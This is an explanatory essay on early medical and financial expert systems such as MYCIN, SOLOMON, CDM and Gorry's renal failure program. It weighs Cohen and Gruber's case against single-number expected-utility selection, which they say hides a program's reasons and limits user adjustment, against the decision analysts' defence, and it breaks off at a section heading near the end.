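# Single-number expected utility and the loss of explanation and control in early expert systems

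## Expert systems, control decisions and expected utility

An expert system is a computer program that gives advice in a specialist field, such as medicine or chemistry, using knowledge obtained from experts. Researchers built the best-known examples in the 1970s and 1980s. They put most of their effort into the knowledge, but a program that advises on a real case also has to decide which question to ask, which test to order or which hypothesis to pursue next. Decision analysis, the practice of modelling a choice with explicit probabilities and utilities, offered a general method for this. The program would calculate a single number, the expected utility, for each available action and take the action with the highest. Paul Cohen and Thomas Gruber, computer scientists at the University of Massachusetts, were among those who objected that such a number hides the reasons for a choice and leaves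 people nothing readable to adjust. Whether they were right depends a good deal on how the programs of the time came to ask their questions.

### Rules and questions

Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), in *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, said that an expert system should solve complex problems at an expert's level, and that people should also be able to understand it and easily add new knowledge to it. Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, who came from decision analysis, defined an expert system by performance alone. In *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (1991), they described it as a system that does at least about as well as a human expert in its field, although they also cared about explanation.

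MYCIN, which Buchanan and Shortliffe helped build at Stanford, advised physicians on antibiotics for infections. It had two main parts, a knowledge base that stored facts and associations about the field and an inference engine that applied them to a case. Most of the knowledge was stored as if-then rules of the form "if there is evidence that A and B are true, conclude that there is evidence that C is true."

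An inference engine can run such rules in either direction. Take the rules "if A, then B" and "if B, then C". A forward-chaining program starts from the data, in this case that A is true, and infers B and then C. A backward-chaining program starts from the goal of finding out about C. It finds a rule that concludes C from B, then one that concludes B from A. Since no rule concludes A, it asks the user. *Rule-Based Expert Systems*, a University of Texas web page, reduces MYCIN's procedure to a function with three branches. If the goal is already a known fact, the function succeeds. Otherwise, if a rule concludes the goal, the function tries to prove each of that rule's conditions in the same way. If no rule does, the program asks the user.

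Two rules from a chest-pain program, adapted from Cohen's *The control of reasoning under uncertainty* (1987), illustrate this. If the pain is behind the breastbone and eating brings it on, then the pain is meal-related. If the pain is meal-related, then there is some support for esophageal spasm, a cramp of the gullet. A backward-chaining program testing for esophageal spasm will ask where the pain is and whether eating brings it on. It asks these questions at that moment only because its search for a proof has reached them, and if the rules were in another order, other questions might come first. Physicians who used MYCIN complained about the order of its questions, as Buchanan and Shortliffe report in *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*.

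An odd order is more than a matter of manners when the answers cost something. Cohen gives an example that he owes to the statistician Glenn Shafer. A patient has disease X, Y or Z. Test A costs $10 and settles whether it is X, but has no bearing on the choice between Y and Z. Test B costs $100 and settles whether it is Y, with no bearing on X or Z. The bill then depends on which test the physician orders first:

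| Patient's disease | A first | B first |
|---|---|---|
| X | $10 | $110 |
| Y | $110 | $100 |
| Z | $110 | $110 |

If B comes first, a patient with X pays $100 for an unnecessary test, whereas if A comes first, a patient with Y pays an extra $10, which Cohen regards as the price of a chance to save $100. He says the same of Z, but a patient with Z needs both tests in either order. On average, A first costs 110 − 100·P(X) dollars and B first costs 110 − 10·P(Y), so the cheaper test should come first unless Y is more than ten times as likely as X. A program that runs tests in the order someone typed the rules will choose the less expensive order only by chance.

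### Three kinds of control decision

A control decision is a program's choice of what to do next. Cohen distinguishes three kinds: focus of attention, control of inference and control of actions. A case in Cohen, Davis, Day and colleagues' *Theory of Endorsements and Reasoning with Uncertainty* (1987) involves all three. A middle-aged man reports episodes of chest pain. He may have angina, in which the heart muscle gets too little blood, or esophageal spasm. The symptoms can be identical, but angina is more dangerous.

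The physician must choose a focus of attention, the part of the problem to work on next. Here the physician focuses on angina because a mistake about it would do more harm and direct physical evidence of a spasm is hard to get, even though angina may not be the likelier diagnosis. Control of inference is the choice of which conclusions to draw from the known facts. Cohen gives the example of a high temperature, which fits dozens if not hundreds of ailments. A doctor who followed up every one would never finish, so a high temperature should bring only a few to mind, as should chest pain.

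Control of actions is the choice of questions, tests and treatments. Physicians call the sequence of steps leading to a diagnosis a workup. This man's workup starts with some questions that cost nothing, followed by an electrocardiogram (EKG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. An EKG detects angina only during an attack, so it will probably show nothing, but it is cheap and a positive result would be conclusive. When it shows nothing, the physician prescribes vasodilators, drugs that widen the blood vessels, without yet knowing whether the man has angina. The drugs protect him if he does, they cost little and have few side effects, and if the pain stops, that is good evidence for angina. The pain does stop, so the physician keeps him on a long-acting form of the drug and eventually suggests a modified stress test to see how much exercise he can tolerate. An angiogram, an X-ray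 of the heart's arteries, would give a definite answer, but it is expensive, risky and very painful, so physicians put it off until they are almost sure of the diagnosis. On other branches of the workup, the evidence makes angina less likely, and the physician switches to the workup for esophageal spasm.

The value of each test depends on the results of earlier ones, so a program cannot rate all the tests at the start and then work down the list. The EKG, for example, comes before the drugs because a positive EKG would make a trial of the drugs redundant as evidence.

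Cohen considers control of actions more important than control of inferences in medical diagnosis, because a wasted test takes a patient's money and time and causes discomfort, while a wasted inference uses some computing time. He allows that an air-traffic control program might miss a deadline by making too many inferences. A program's control strategy is the method it uses to make control decisions. A control feature is a named property that the strategy can refer to, such as the dangerousness of a disease or the cost of a test.

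### Expected utility

Decision analysis brings two sets of numbers to a choice of this sort. Probabilities express how likely each outcome is if one takes a given action, and utilities express how much the decision maker wants each outcome. For an action *a* with possible outcomes *o*, the expected utility is

EU(*a*) = Σₒ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*)

that is, the utility of every possible outcome, weighted by its probability under that action and summed. The rule is to take the action for which this sum is highest.

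Albert (1978), in *Decision Theory in Medicine*, considers whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.5. He assigns a utility of 1.0 to staying dry in the rain and 0 to getting wet. In dry weather, carrying the umbrella has a utility of 0.9 and walking without it 1.0. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, while leaving it at home has 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.50. Taking the umbrella is therefore the better choice, and remains so unless the chance of rain falls below one in eleven. This kind of check is called a sensitivity analysis, in which analysts vary a doubtful number over its plausible range to see whether the choice changes.

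Decision analysts obtain utilities such as 0.9 by offering people gambles. If somebody is indifferent between carrying a useless umbrella for certain and a lottery with a 90% chance of the best outcome and a 10% chance of the worst, then the useless umbrella has a utility of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Henrion and colleagues treat a probability as a person's degree of belief given what that person knows, so an expert can supply one even when nobody has collected data.

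Feldman and Sproull gave the most direct argument for reducing a decision to one number in *Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence II* (1977), where they wrote that it allows "comparing the incomparable". Flying is faster and safer than driving but costs more and is subject to delay. Expected utilities determine which to choose and how far the fare would have to rise to change the choice. A program without them needs rules for every combination of goals and circumstances, and each new alternative may require a good deal of reprogramming. In Feldman and Sproull's example, a hungry monkey must push a box under some bananas and climb on it. The box may be wooden, which will bear the monkey, or cardboard, which will not. Effort and reliability have no natural common unit, but the calculation supplies a rate of exchange between them. With the costs Feldman and Sproull assign to walking, pushing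 and climbing, a less convenient box becomes the better choice once its chance of being wooden exceeds that of the most convenient box by more than 0.11.

Often the options differ in several respects at once. Each such respect, for instance money, risk or discomfort, is an attribute, and multi-attribute utility theory provides ways of combining attributes into a single score. The simplest is the additive form

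v(*a*) = Σᵢ wᵢ · vᵢ(*a*)

where vᵢ(*a*) is the score of action *a* on attribute *i*, usually from 0 for the worst level to 1 for the best, and wᵢ is the weight that sets how much the attribute counts. The weights usually add up to 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that a stress test scores 0.8 for cheapness, 0.6 for comfort and 0.5 for the strength of its evidence, while an angiogram scores 0.2, 0.1 and 1.0. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the stress test comes to 0.59 and the angiogram to 0.57. Move a tenth of the weight from comfort to evidence and the totals become 0.58 and 0.66, so that the angiogram wins.

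Adding the scores makes sense only if the importance of a change in one attribute does not depend on the levels of the others. A patient who will accept pain in a quick test but not in a long one violates that condition, and an analyst would need a more complicated formula for such a patient. When outcomes are uncertain, the same kind of weighted sum can serve as U(*o*) in the expected utility formula if the patient's preferences between gambles meet a similar condition. In either case the program computes one combined score per action, and if it chooses by comparing only those scores, it is using single-number selection.

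### The value of information

Tests and questions are peculiar actions, since their main product is knowledge. Decision analysis values them by what they do for a later choice. The value of information of a piece of evidence *E* is the amount by which expected utility rises if one obtains the evidence before deciding:

VOI(*E*) = Σₑ P(*e*) · maxₐ EU(*a* | *e*) − maxₐ EU(*a*)

Here *e* ranges over the possible results. The formula takes the expected utility of the best action given each result, averages it over the results, and subtracts the expected utility of the best action without the evidence.

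In Albert's umbrella example, suppose a perfect forecast is available. Half the time it predicts rain, and the walker takes the umbrella. The other half it predicts dry weather, and the walker leaves the umbrella at home. The utility is 1.0 in both cases, so expected utility is 1.0 with the forecast, compared with 0.95 without it, and the forecast is worth 0.05. If getting the forecast reduces utility by more than that, the walker should carry the umbrella without consulting it.

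Evidence that could not change the decision has no value in this sense. In another of Albert's examples, a physician thinks there is a 0.5 chance that a patient has active tuberculosis. The skin test is positive in 95% of patients who have it but also, on Albert's figures, in 80% of those who do not. Bayes' theorem, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a probability of 0.54 after a positive result and 0.20 after a negative one. If the physician would treat at any probability above 0.10, both results lead to treatment and the test has no value. The test has some value if the physician would treat only above 0.30, because a negative result would then rule out treatment.

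This standard is stricter than Cohen's principle of efficiency, which rules out actions that cannot change one's belief in any hypothesis. The skin test does change beliefs, so Cohen's principle would not rule it out. In practice, though, Cohen's physician reasons much as a decision analyst would. Cohen explains that the physician treats the man with chest pain before ordering a stress test because treatment would probably follow the test anyway, so the physician does not need the stronger evidence it would provide. This is a value-of-information argument expressed in words. Cohen and the decision analysts therefore agree that a program should weigh what a test can achieve against its cost, but they disagree about how the program should represent those considerations.

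The calculation grows quickly for a whole workup. The value of the EKG depends on what the physician would do after each result and what those actions would lead to, so a full calculation must cover a branching tree of actions and outcomes. Albert warns that such trees become "very 'bushy' and unwieldy", and that pruning them is entirely a matter of judgement.

### Explanation and control

In this dispute, explaining a choice means saying why the program chose one action over another. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a program that tries to rule out angina before esophageal spasm. Asked why, it should be able to reply that a mistake about angina has worse consequences, that direct evidence for or against a spasm is hard to find, and that this patient is at risk of heart disease, so confirming a spasm would not rule heart disease out. A physician can disagree with any of these reasons,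 for instance by pointing out that the patient is not at risk.

Decision analysts also thought that numbers needed explanation. According to Henrion and colleagues, an analyst who merely presents the expected utility of each option and tells decision makers to choose the highest "is unlikely to be effective". They want decision makers to see why one option beats another and which assumptions the result depends on. Buchanan and Shortliffe held that physicians would accept a program only if it gave them enough of its reasoning to decide whether to follow its advice.

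Control is a person's ability to change the program's choices predictably. Buchanan and Shortliffe required that people be able to correct or extend a program's knowledge, ideally without touching its code. Being easy to change is not enough for control, because anyone can change a number. A physician who wants fewer painful tests has control only if they can change something that will reliably reduce those tests and leave the rest of the program's behaviour mostly the same.

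The literature uses "control" in two senses. When Cohen writes about control, or Buchanan and Shortliffe about a "control structure", they mean the program's own direction of its next step. "Control decision", "control strategy" and "control feature" also use the word this way. In "loss of control", it means what people can do to the program. A program with an elaborate control strategy may therefore give its users hardly any control.

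A program can also provide explanation without control, or control without explanation. A user may fully understand why a program prefers one test but be unable to change that preference, or may be able to adjust a dozen weights without knowing what any of them will do. Builders of expert systems nevertheless tended to pursue explanation and control together. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, a study of MYCIN's rules, argues that explicitly writing down a program's strategy and the structure and justification of its knowledge makes the program easier both to understand and to modify.

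## What is lost when several criteria become one number

Cohen's objection to single scores began as an argument about belief. Many expert systems attached a number to each rule to represent the degree of belief in it. *A Theory of Heuristic Reasoning About Uncertainty* (Cohen and Grinberg, 1983) discusses two such rules from investment advice. The first is that advanced age implies a low tolerance of risk, and the expert who supplied it gave it a degree of belief of 0.6. The second, with a degree of belief of 0.8, is that a client with a low tolerance of risk should hold mostly bonds. For an elderly client, the program multiplies the two numbers and assigns the advice about bonds a degree of belief of 0.48.

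Cohen and Grinberg pointed out that the meaning of the 0.6 was unclear. It might be the proportion of elderly people who dislike risk, or the strength of the expert's conviction. The expert presumably had reasons for and against the rule, but the program stored only the number, from which nobody could recover them. Such a program could list the inferences that led to a conclusion but could not explain why those inferences should be believed.

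The missing reasons also matter when circumstances change. In one of Cohen and Grinberg's examples, a court convicted a man on eyewitness testimony, and the police later caught the real culprit, who looked very much like him. The testimony had depended on the assumption that people look distinctive. Once that assumption failed, the first man's alibi outweighed the testimony. A program that had stored the testimony only as a high degree of belief could not have connected the second arrest with it.

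### Endorsements

Cohen and Grinberg proposed to keep the reasons as symbols, called endorsements. Each endorsement is attached to a conclusion and records a reason to believe or doubt it, such as that the evidence is direct, that the conclusion depends on an assumption, or that two sources agree. They compared the process to a bureaucracy in which each official checks a proposal before passing it on, and confidence in the proposal depends on who has approved it.

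Cohen and Grinberg's main example is a client's interest income. A program estimates it at $35,000 from the client's holdings and current interest rates, but the client reports $40,000. The program's estimate carries the endorsement that it depends on an assumption about rates, which change daily. The client's figure counts as direct evidence, so the program prefers it. When the program later needs the client's total income, of which interest is only one part, the $5,000 discrepancy matters less, so the program can go back and average the two figures. They think it makes little sense to call a figure certain without saying what it will be used for.

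*Theory of Endorsements and Reasoning with Uncertainty* illustrates the same idea with a ranking of animals by "nastiness". Sharks and vipers come at the top, shrews somewhat lower and koalas at the bottom. Several features can make an animal nasty, and the ranking doesn't show which ones each animal has, though anyone who has to deal with the animals needs to know. Cohen and his colleagues thought uncertainty was composite in the same way. They preferred "As far as I know, you're healthy" to "I'm pretty sure you're healthy", because the patient can tell from the first wording that the doubt comes from gaps in the speaker's knowledge.

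They tested the theory in a program called SOLOMON, which used rules about managing investments. To decide whether a conclusion was certain enough, SOLOMON required a particular combination of endorsements for each goal. A used-car salesman's word, for example, might be good enough on last night's football result but not on anything in which he has an interest. MYCIN, by contrast, ignored anything with a degree of belief below 0.2, whatever the purpose.

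Endorsements also had problems. SOLOMON passed every endorsement of a premise on to the conclusion, so after a few inferences it had accumulated a long list, much of it irrelevant. A later program, HMMM, worked out which of several known plans a computer user was following. It had rules for deleting an endorsement when later evidence addressed the doubt it recorded. For instance, if two consecutive actions fitted the same plan, HMMM deleted the endorsement recording that the first might have been a mistake. Cohen and colleagues found it unintuitive to delete the doubt entirely when the evidence had only reduced it, so they gave the endorsements numerical weights.

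The work eventually stalled on the question of where endorsements came from and what they meant. "May be a mistake" looks like a reason to an English speaker, but in the program it was an arbitrary symbol whose meaning came from the rules for combining it with other symbols. A program can therefore print a readable reason that has little to do with how it reached its conclusion. Keeping reasons separate lets people inspect them, but the program still has to weigh them somehow when they conflict, as the return of weights in HMMM suggests.

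### From beliefs to actions

By 1987 Cohen had turned from what a program should believe to what it should do, observing in *Steps Towards Programs That Manage Uncertainty* (Cohen, 1987) that methods for assessing the credibility of a hypothesis do not tell a program how to act when it is uncertain. A commuter who does not know whether the weekday bus runs at weekends can drive without working out how likely it is to run. Likewise, the physician in the chest-pain case focused on angina because it was dangerous rather than because it was likely.

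Sometimes a single number is enough. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a plane that has crashed in dense jungle. The searchers divide the map into squares, estimate the probability that the plane is in each, and start with the most probable. Probability is enough here because the squares in the example differ only in probability. If some squares were swamp, or if survivors in some squares had less time, the searchers would have several criteria to combine.

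Some programs already combined several criteria to choose actions. Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program, ranked its possible next steps with a numerical equation. Cohen and his colleagues complained that such numerical assessments "hide the reasons for performing one action over another".

This complaint combines four claims that can be true or false independently. The first, a matter of arithmetic, is that a sum can give the same value to actions with quite different merits. The second is that explaining an action requires its separate scores on benefit, money, discomfort and so on. The third is that a person who wants to steer the program needs named features to adjust. The fourth is that experts find it easier to give reasons than weights.

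Cohen argued for named features by pointing to how physicians describe their strategies. They talk about taking a history, narrowing the possibilities and avoiding invasive tests. The programmer had to translate this into agendas and evaluation functions, and changing the strategy could then take days of programming or adjusting low-level parameters. Cohen wanted a medical program to proceed differently with a patient who needs immediate attention than with one who is stable, so its strategy would have to be able to refer to features such as urgency, cost and reliability.

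The evidence about experts comes largely from Gruber's *Automated Knowledge Acquisition for Strategic Knowledge* (1989). When asked how to choose diagnostic tests, a physician gave aims such as "do the cheap, quick tests first" or protecting the patient from a dangerous illness. Such aims are easier to produce than a set of weights, but Gruber acknowledged that they leave a good deal out. A program still needs rules for when a disease counts as dangerous and for what to do if the only test for it is slow and expensive.

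Gruber also considered whether the reasons experts give are their real ones. In experiments, people explaining their past decisions often cite plausible theories instead of what influenced them, and physicians may teach one strategy and practise another. He replied that his method needed experts only to justify their choices, not to describe their own thinking. That is a fair reply if the aim is a program that acts on good reasons, but it does not show that the stated reasons, taken together, would reproduce the expert's choices.

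### Three tests and one score

A small example with invented figures shows what a sum leaves out. A program scores each action by its benefit to the diagnosis, minus its cost in money, minus the discomfort it causes:

| Action | Benefit | Money | Discomfort | Score | Score if money counts for nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Stress test | 8 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Angiogram | 12 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 7 |

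The question and the stress test tie at 3. The question costs nothing and reveals little, while the stress test reveals much more but costs money and causes some discomfort. A program that has only the totals must break the tie arbitrarily, and it can explain why it prefers the stress test to the angiogram only by reporting that 3 is more than 2. The profiles show that the angiogram offers 4 more points of benefit but costs 2 points more in money and causes 3 points more discomfort. A physician who thinks the difference in discomfort is exaggerated can then dispute that figure.

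Suppose next that an urgent case comes in and the physician wants the program to ignore expense. The only way to do this is to change the weight on money from 1 to 0. The scores become 3, 6 and 7, and the program switches to the angiogram, the most painful of the three tests, although the physician said nothing about pain. It will also order an angiogram for every later patient, urgent or not, until somebody changes the weight back.

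Smaller changes are hard to predict as well. If the weight on money is *w*, the question scores 3, the stress test 6 − 3*w* and the angiogram 7 − 5*w*. The angiogram scores highest when *w* is below 0.5, the stress test when it is between 0.5 and 1, and the question when it is above 1. Nobody could work out these thresholds from the weight alone, because they depend on the figures for all three tests, and a fourth test might move them. A weight of 0 also makes the program ignore price, so it would give the same score to a $10 test and a $100 test that were equally good and equally comfortable.

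The physician meant that expense should be ignored if the patient's condition is urgent. A program could apply this as a rule, or it could give money a weight of 0 for urgent patients and 1 for the rest, and still compare one score per test. In both cases, somebody first has to give the program a feature that represents urgency.

### Deciding without a sum

Cohen and his colleagues argue against decision analysis in "Why Not Just Rely on the Decision Sciences?", a part of *Theory of Endorsements and Reasoning with Uncertainty*. Most of their argument concerns the labour involved. An analyst has to interview people at length and get them to put a monetary value on things like environmental damage or an education. The analyst must also specify every alternative, outcome, probability and utility before calculating anything, so a model that took a lot of work to build may contain much that turns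 out not to affect the choice. Cohen also thought decision analysis was unlikely to succeed as a way of choosing a program's actions, because it requires such a large tree of outcomes.

In the discussion that follows, Cohen and his colleagues criticise "collapsing all relevant factors of a decision into a single measure". They say that some factors have no obvious common scale. They also make a point not implied by the argument so far, that the combined figure is hard to interpret because the uncertainty in it is no longer visible.

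Cohen and his colleagues also appealed to studies of how people decide. Ola Svenson found that people choosing a house thought of new attributes as they went along, and that their attributes became more specific. In another study, people first discarded the options that fell short on some attribute and then compared the rest in pairs. These findings fit poorly with a method that requires a complete list of attributes at the start. But they only describe what people do, and Cohen and his colleagues accepted that such shortcuts sometimes lead to mistakes.

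Their alternative was a program called CDM, after "constructive decision making", an approach that Adele Howe and Cohen developed. CDM compares two options on two attributes at a time, such as the quality and flavour of apples and oranges. It records whether the options differ significantly on each attribute, whether the two attributes favour different options, and which attribute, if either, is more important. With minor duplicates removed, the possible answers give 23 types of situation. For each type, CDM has a list of suitable next steps, such as asking for a missing fact, replacing an attribute that does not separate the options, adding another attribute or making the decision.

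In a recorded session, a user had to choose between two houses, Charming Cape and Castle. The user began with commuting. Castle had better roads, but both houses were half an hour away, so the program asked for an attribute that might separate them better than travelling time. The user gave mileage, which was 10 miles for Charming Cape and 20 for Castle. Roads and mileage now favoured different houses, and the user considered neither more important. Asked for another attribute, the user said that Charming Cape was on a snow route. The program then asked whether mileage and the snow route together mattered more than the roads, and the user said yes.

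The session continued in this way through privacy, appearance and size. CDM then recommended Charming Cape and listed its reasons. Commuting and appearance were significant points in favour of Charming Cape, privacy was an insignificant one, and size favoured Castle. This is a much better explanation than a total, but it leaves out why commuting and appearance should outweigh size. The user made that judgement, and CDM only recorded it.

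Cohen and colleagues admitted that their method put the burden of assessment on the user. For this reason, CDM was not yet part of any program that had to make its own control decisions, since such a program would have no user to ask and would have to produce the judgements itself. CDM handled only two options, and it displayed a warning at the start that users could not override its choice. The method avoids a common scale, but Cohen and colleagues did not show that a program can choose well without one.

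CDM's descriptions lose information too. The program records only that apples are significantly better in quality, not by how much, so two pairs of fruit with very different profiles can get the same description. The user can compensate when judging which attribute is more important, but only by considering the sizes of the differences, which the program has left out.

### The case for the single number

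Feldman and Sproull anticipated much of this dispute in 1977. They acknowledged that a single number might seem to rule out the best strategy in some cases, and answered with what they called the central theorem of decision theory: if the outcomes have known utilities and probabilities, any admissible strategy is equivalent to one that maximises expected utility. A strategy is admissible if no other does at least as well in all circumstances and better in some. Feldman and Sproull did not prove the theorem, but referred readers to a textbook by Morris DeGroot.

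A closely related result, the representation theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, concerns a person's preferences between gambles. It assumes that the person can compare any two gambles and that their preferences are never circular. It also assumes that any outcome, however good or bad, can be offset by something else if its probability is small enough, and that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference between them. If these conditions hold, there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

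By the theorem, if the utilities are right, a person is indifferent between two actions with equal expected utility, so it does not matter which one the program takes. If a physician strongly prefers the question to the stress test despite a tie, the figures in the table are wrong, and the remedy is to correct them. The requirement that preferences not be circular also counts somewhat against CDM, which Cohen and his colleagues acknowledge ignores consistency. A user who compared three houses two at a time could prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, a circle that fixed scores cannot produce.

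The theorem shows that a suitable number exists for anyone whose choices are consistent enough, including someone who follows rules, but it does not require a program to calculate that number. Gruber conceded that one could describe the choices of ASK, his own rule-based program, in terms of expected utility. The theorem therefore cannot show whether a physician will find a utility function or a set of rules easier to understand and adjust.

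Feldman and Sproull also had an answer to the complaint about hidden reasons. In their scheme, a program can list the resources each step of a plan uses, such as time, energy and money, and keep a running total of each. It combines these totals into a utility only when it needs to compare plans, so it could report that one plan was faster and another cheaper, and still choose between them by a single score.

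Feldman and Sproull also thought that numbers could make a program easier to change, because the information about trade-offs is "localized and easily modifiable". If engineers speed up a robot's vision software, for example, they need only reduce the cost of looking, and the program will look more often where that is worthwhile. It would be less obvious how to revise a set of symbolic rules about when to look. They have a point, but in their example a known cost changes by a known amount. The physician who says "never mind the expense" has a kind of patient in mind, but no specific amount by which to change the cost.

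A numerical model can even yield readable rules. In Feldman and Sproull's example of a monkey that needs a box to reach some bananas, the monkey can thump a box to find out whether it is wood or cardboard. One of their rules is that a monkey less than 50 units from the box should thump it first unless the box is within 3 units of the bananas. The 3 comes from their figures. Thumping costs 10, pushing costs 10 per unit of distance and climbing costs 20. One box in five is cardboard, and thumping it saves the monkey a useless push and climb. If the box is *d* units from the bananas, the expected saving is 0.2 × (10*d* + 20), which exceeds 10 when *d* is greater than 3. In other words, a test is worth its cost if the job it might save is big enough. We can give this explanation because the model keeps the costs and the probability separate.

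A decision analyst would also object to the way the physician dealt with urgency in the three-test example. Urgency means that a delayed or mistaken diagnosis would do more harm, so it belongs in the utilities of the outcomes. Better information is then worth more to an urgent patient. If it is worth twice as much, the benefits become 6, 16 and 24 and the scores become 6, 11 and 14, so the program orders the angiogram. A stable patient's scores remain 3, 3 and 2. Nobody has to change a weight by hand or remember to change it back, and the program still prefers the cheaper of two equally good tests.

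This is a better solution than setting the money weight to 0, but it assumes that somebody has modelled the harm of delay, which Cohen and his colleagues thought would take too much work. Feldman and Sproull agreed that modelling could be very difficult, citing in particular the many conditional probabilities that a sequence of tests may require. The effort is easier to justify when the stakes are high. Gruber noted that analysts had successfully modelled the decision whether to perform an angiogram, which may lead to open-heart surgery, whereas most steps in a workup have smaller stakes.

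### Discarded parts and missing parts

Only the arithmetical claim, that different options can receive the same score, holds for practically every combined score. If a program trades discomfort against benefit, some uncomfortable, informative test will score the same as some comfortable, less informative one. Such ties result from the trade-off itself, so they remain even if the program also stores the separate values for discomfort and benefit. They do not necessarily make the choice worse.

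If an explanation needs the profile, a program that adds up the parts and then discards them cannot explain its choice. If the program keeps 8, 3 and 2 beside the total of 3, it can compare the stress test with the others on each point. Later programs also explained expected-utility choices from their stored components.

Storing the components of a number is possible only if the program had them to begin with. The 0.6 on the investment rule came from an expert as a single figure. Cohen and colleagues noted that experts sometimes gave a rule a high number because it was important or useful, even if it was not very accurate. Nobody could later tell how much of the number reflected accuracy and how much reflected importance. The 8 for the stress test's benefit may have the same problem. If an expert supplied it, the program can report that the test is informative, but not what it might reveal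 or how that would affect treatment. If the program calculated the 8 as a value of information, the probabilities and consequences behind it are available.

Control depends even more on what the model contains. A program that doesn't represent urgency cannot treat urgent patients differently, whether it uses a weighted sum or rules. A scoring program can respond to urgency once the model includes it. But any weighted sum is still hard to adjust, because each weight applies to every comparison in which its attribute differs. Someone who changes a weight to correct one choice will probably alter others, and has to recalculate the scores to find out which.

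The claim about experts is more about how people build a program than about how the program chooses. Physicians may well find it easier to give a reason such as "cheap, quick tests first" than a weight of 0.3, and a program can use that reason directly when no other reason conflicts with it. When reasons do conflict, someone must still decide how much discomfort a better diagnosis is worth. CDM left that decision to its user, and HMMM went back to using numbers.

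## The acute renal failure program: choosing tests by expected utility

Anthony Gorry of MIT built one of the first programs to choose medical tests and treatments by expected utility. The program dealt with acute renal failure, a sudden loss of kidney function. Gorry described it in the *American Journal of Medicine* in 1973 with Jerome Kassirer, Alvin Essig and William Schwartz. Peter Szolovits, an MIT computer scientist who later rebuilt the program, thinks the paper was the first of its kind in the journal.

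Acute renal failure suited the method. If somebody who was well yesterday stops producing urine today, there is probably one cause, so the program could assume that the patient had exactly one of the diseases on its list. The choice of tests also mattered, because the patient may die and a badly chosen test can make the illness worse. Gorry (1972), in *Computer-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making Project*, wrote that he had already tried the method on bone tumours, with nine groups of disease, and on congenital heart disease, with 35 diseases. The program diagnosed both about as well as specialists did, but the tests were so cheap that it hardly mattered how many it requested or in what order.

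### Questions chosen for their information

The 1973 version covered 14 diseases. It could ask 27 questions, order three invasive tests and recommend eight treatments, according to *Decision Analysis & Decision Support*, MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides based on the article. Even if questions always come before tests and tests before treatments, there are about 10³⁰ possible sequences of these actions. The program therefore worked in two phases, and in the first it looked only one question ahead.

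The first phase used cheap questions about such things as age, blood pressure and the contents of the urine. After each answer, the program revised the probability of every disease by Bayes' theorem. It chose the next question by entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over the diseases:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of disease *i*. Two diseases at 0.5 each have an entropy of 1 bit. At 0.9 and 0.1 the entropy is 0.47, and at 0.99 and 0.01 it is 0.08. For each question, the program worked out the entropy that would remain after each possible answer, averaged these figures according to how likely the answers were, and asked the question with the lowest average.

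The program's figures for protein in the urine show how this works. The three diseases in the table are functional renal failure (a category that doesn't specify why the kidneys function poorly), acute tubular necrosis (damage to the kidney's tubules), and acute glomerulonephritis (inflammation of the kidney's filters). The first row gives the starting probabilities, and the other rows follow from them by Bayes' theorem.

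| Protein in urine | Chance of this result | Functional failure | Tubular necrosis | Glomerulonephritis | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | – | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 2.5 |
| None | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.002 | 1.2 |
| Trace to moderate | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 2.3 |
| Heavy | 0.19 | 0.002 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 2.3 |

On average, the answer reduces the entropy from 2.5 bits to about 1.8. Most of the reduction comes from finding no protein. Heavy protein practically rules out functional failure but leaves several other diseases possible.

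In its first phase, the program chose questions by entropy rather than expected utility. Entropy doesn't measure what the diseases do to the patient. If two diseases are equally likely and call for the same treatment, a question that separates them removes a full bit of entropy, but its value of information is zero. The program also assigned no disutility to individual questions and tried only to ask as few as possible.

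### Tests and treatments chosen by expected utility

The second phase began when one disease reached a probability of 95%, a threshold that Szolovits calls arbitrary. The program then built a decision tree for the invasive tests (a biopsy and two kinds of X-ray examination) and the treatments, which included antibiotics, steroids and surgery.

In *Uncertainty and Decisions in Medical Informatics*, Szolovits works through a decision tree for a man with a gangrenous foot, a simplified case from the New England Medical Center with fictitious numbers. Death has a utility of 0 and full health 1,000. The man values life without the foot at 850 and life without the whole leg at 700. Amputating the foot now is worth 841.5, which is 850 reduced by a 1% risk of death. The alternative is to treat the infection with medicine, but if that fails he must choose again, between losing the leg, worth 686,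 and more medicine, worth 597. The calculation starts from this last choice, takes the higher value, 686, and averages it with the other possible results of the first course of medicine. This gives medicine a value of 871.5, 30 points more than immediate amputation.

A sensitivity analysis shows that amputation becomes the better choice if the man values life without the foot above about 880. At 900, for example, amputation would be worth 891. Here a single number does give the patient control, because it represents something he can think about and its effect on the choice is easy to calculate.

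The kidney program's utilities were cruder. In the 1973 version, a treatment could leave the patient improved, unchanged or worse, with utilities of 5,000, −2,500 and −5,000. With these figures, leaving the patient unchanged has the same expected utility as a gamble with a 25% chance of improvement and a 75% chance of getting worse. The program also subtracted a penalty for each invasive test. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that the best treatment has a 60% chance of leaving the patient improved, a 30% chance of unchanged and a 10% chance of worse. Its expected utility is 3,000 − 750 − 500 = 1,750. If a biopsy would improve the choice of treatment enough to raise this to 2,100, the program orders the biopsy if its penalty is less than 350.

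For the earlier version that he described in 1972, with 15 diseases, Gorry had a kidney specialist estimate each probability and derived the utilities from the specialist's choices between gambles. The utility of a test covered its pain, price and danger to the patient, and the skilled staff time it took. That version had no separate phase for questions. At every step it compared treating at once with doing one more test, and it stopped testing when no test was expected to reduce the risk of treatment enough to outweigh the test's own drawbacks.

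### Agreement with the specialists

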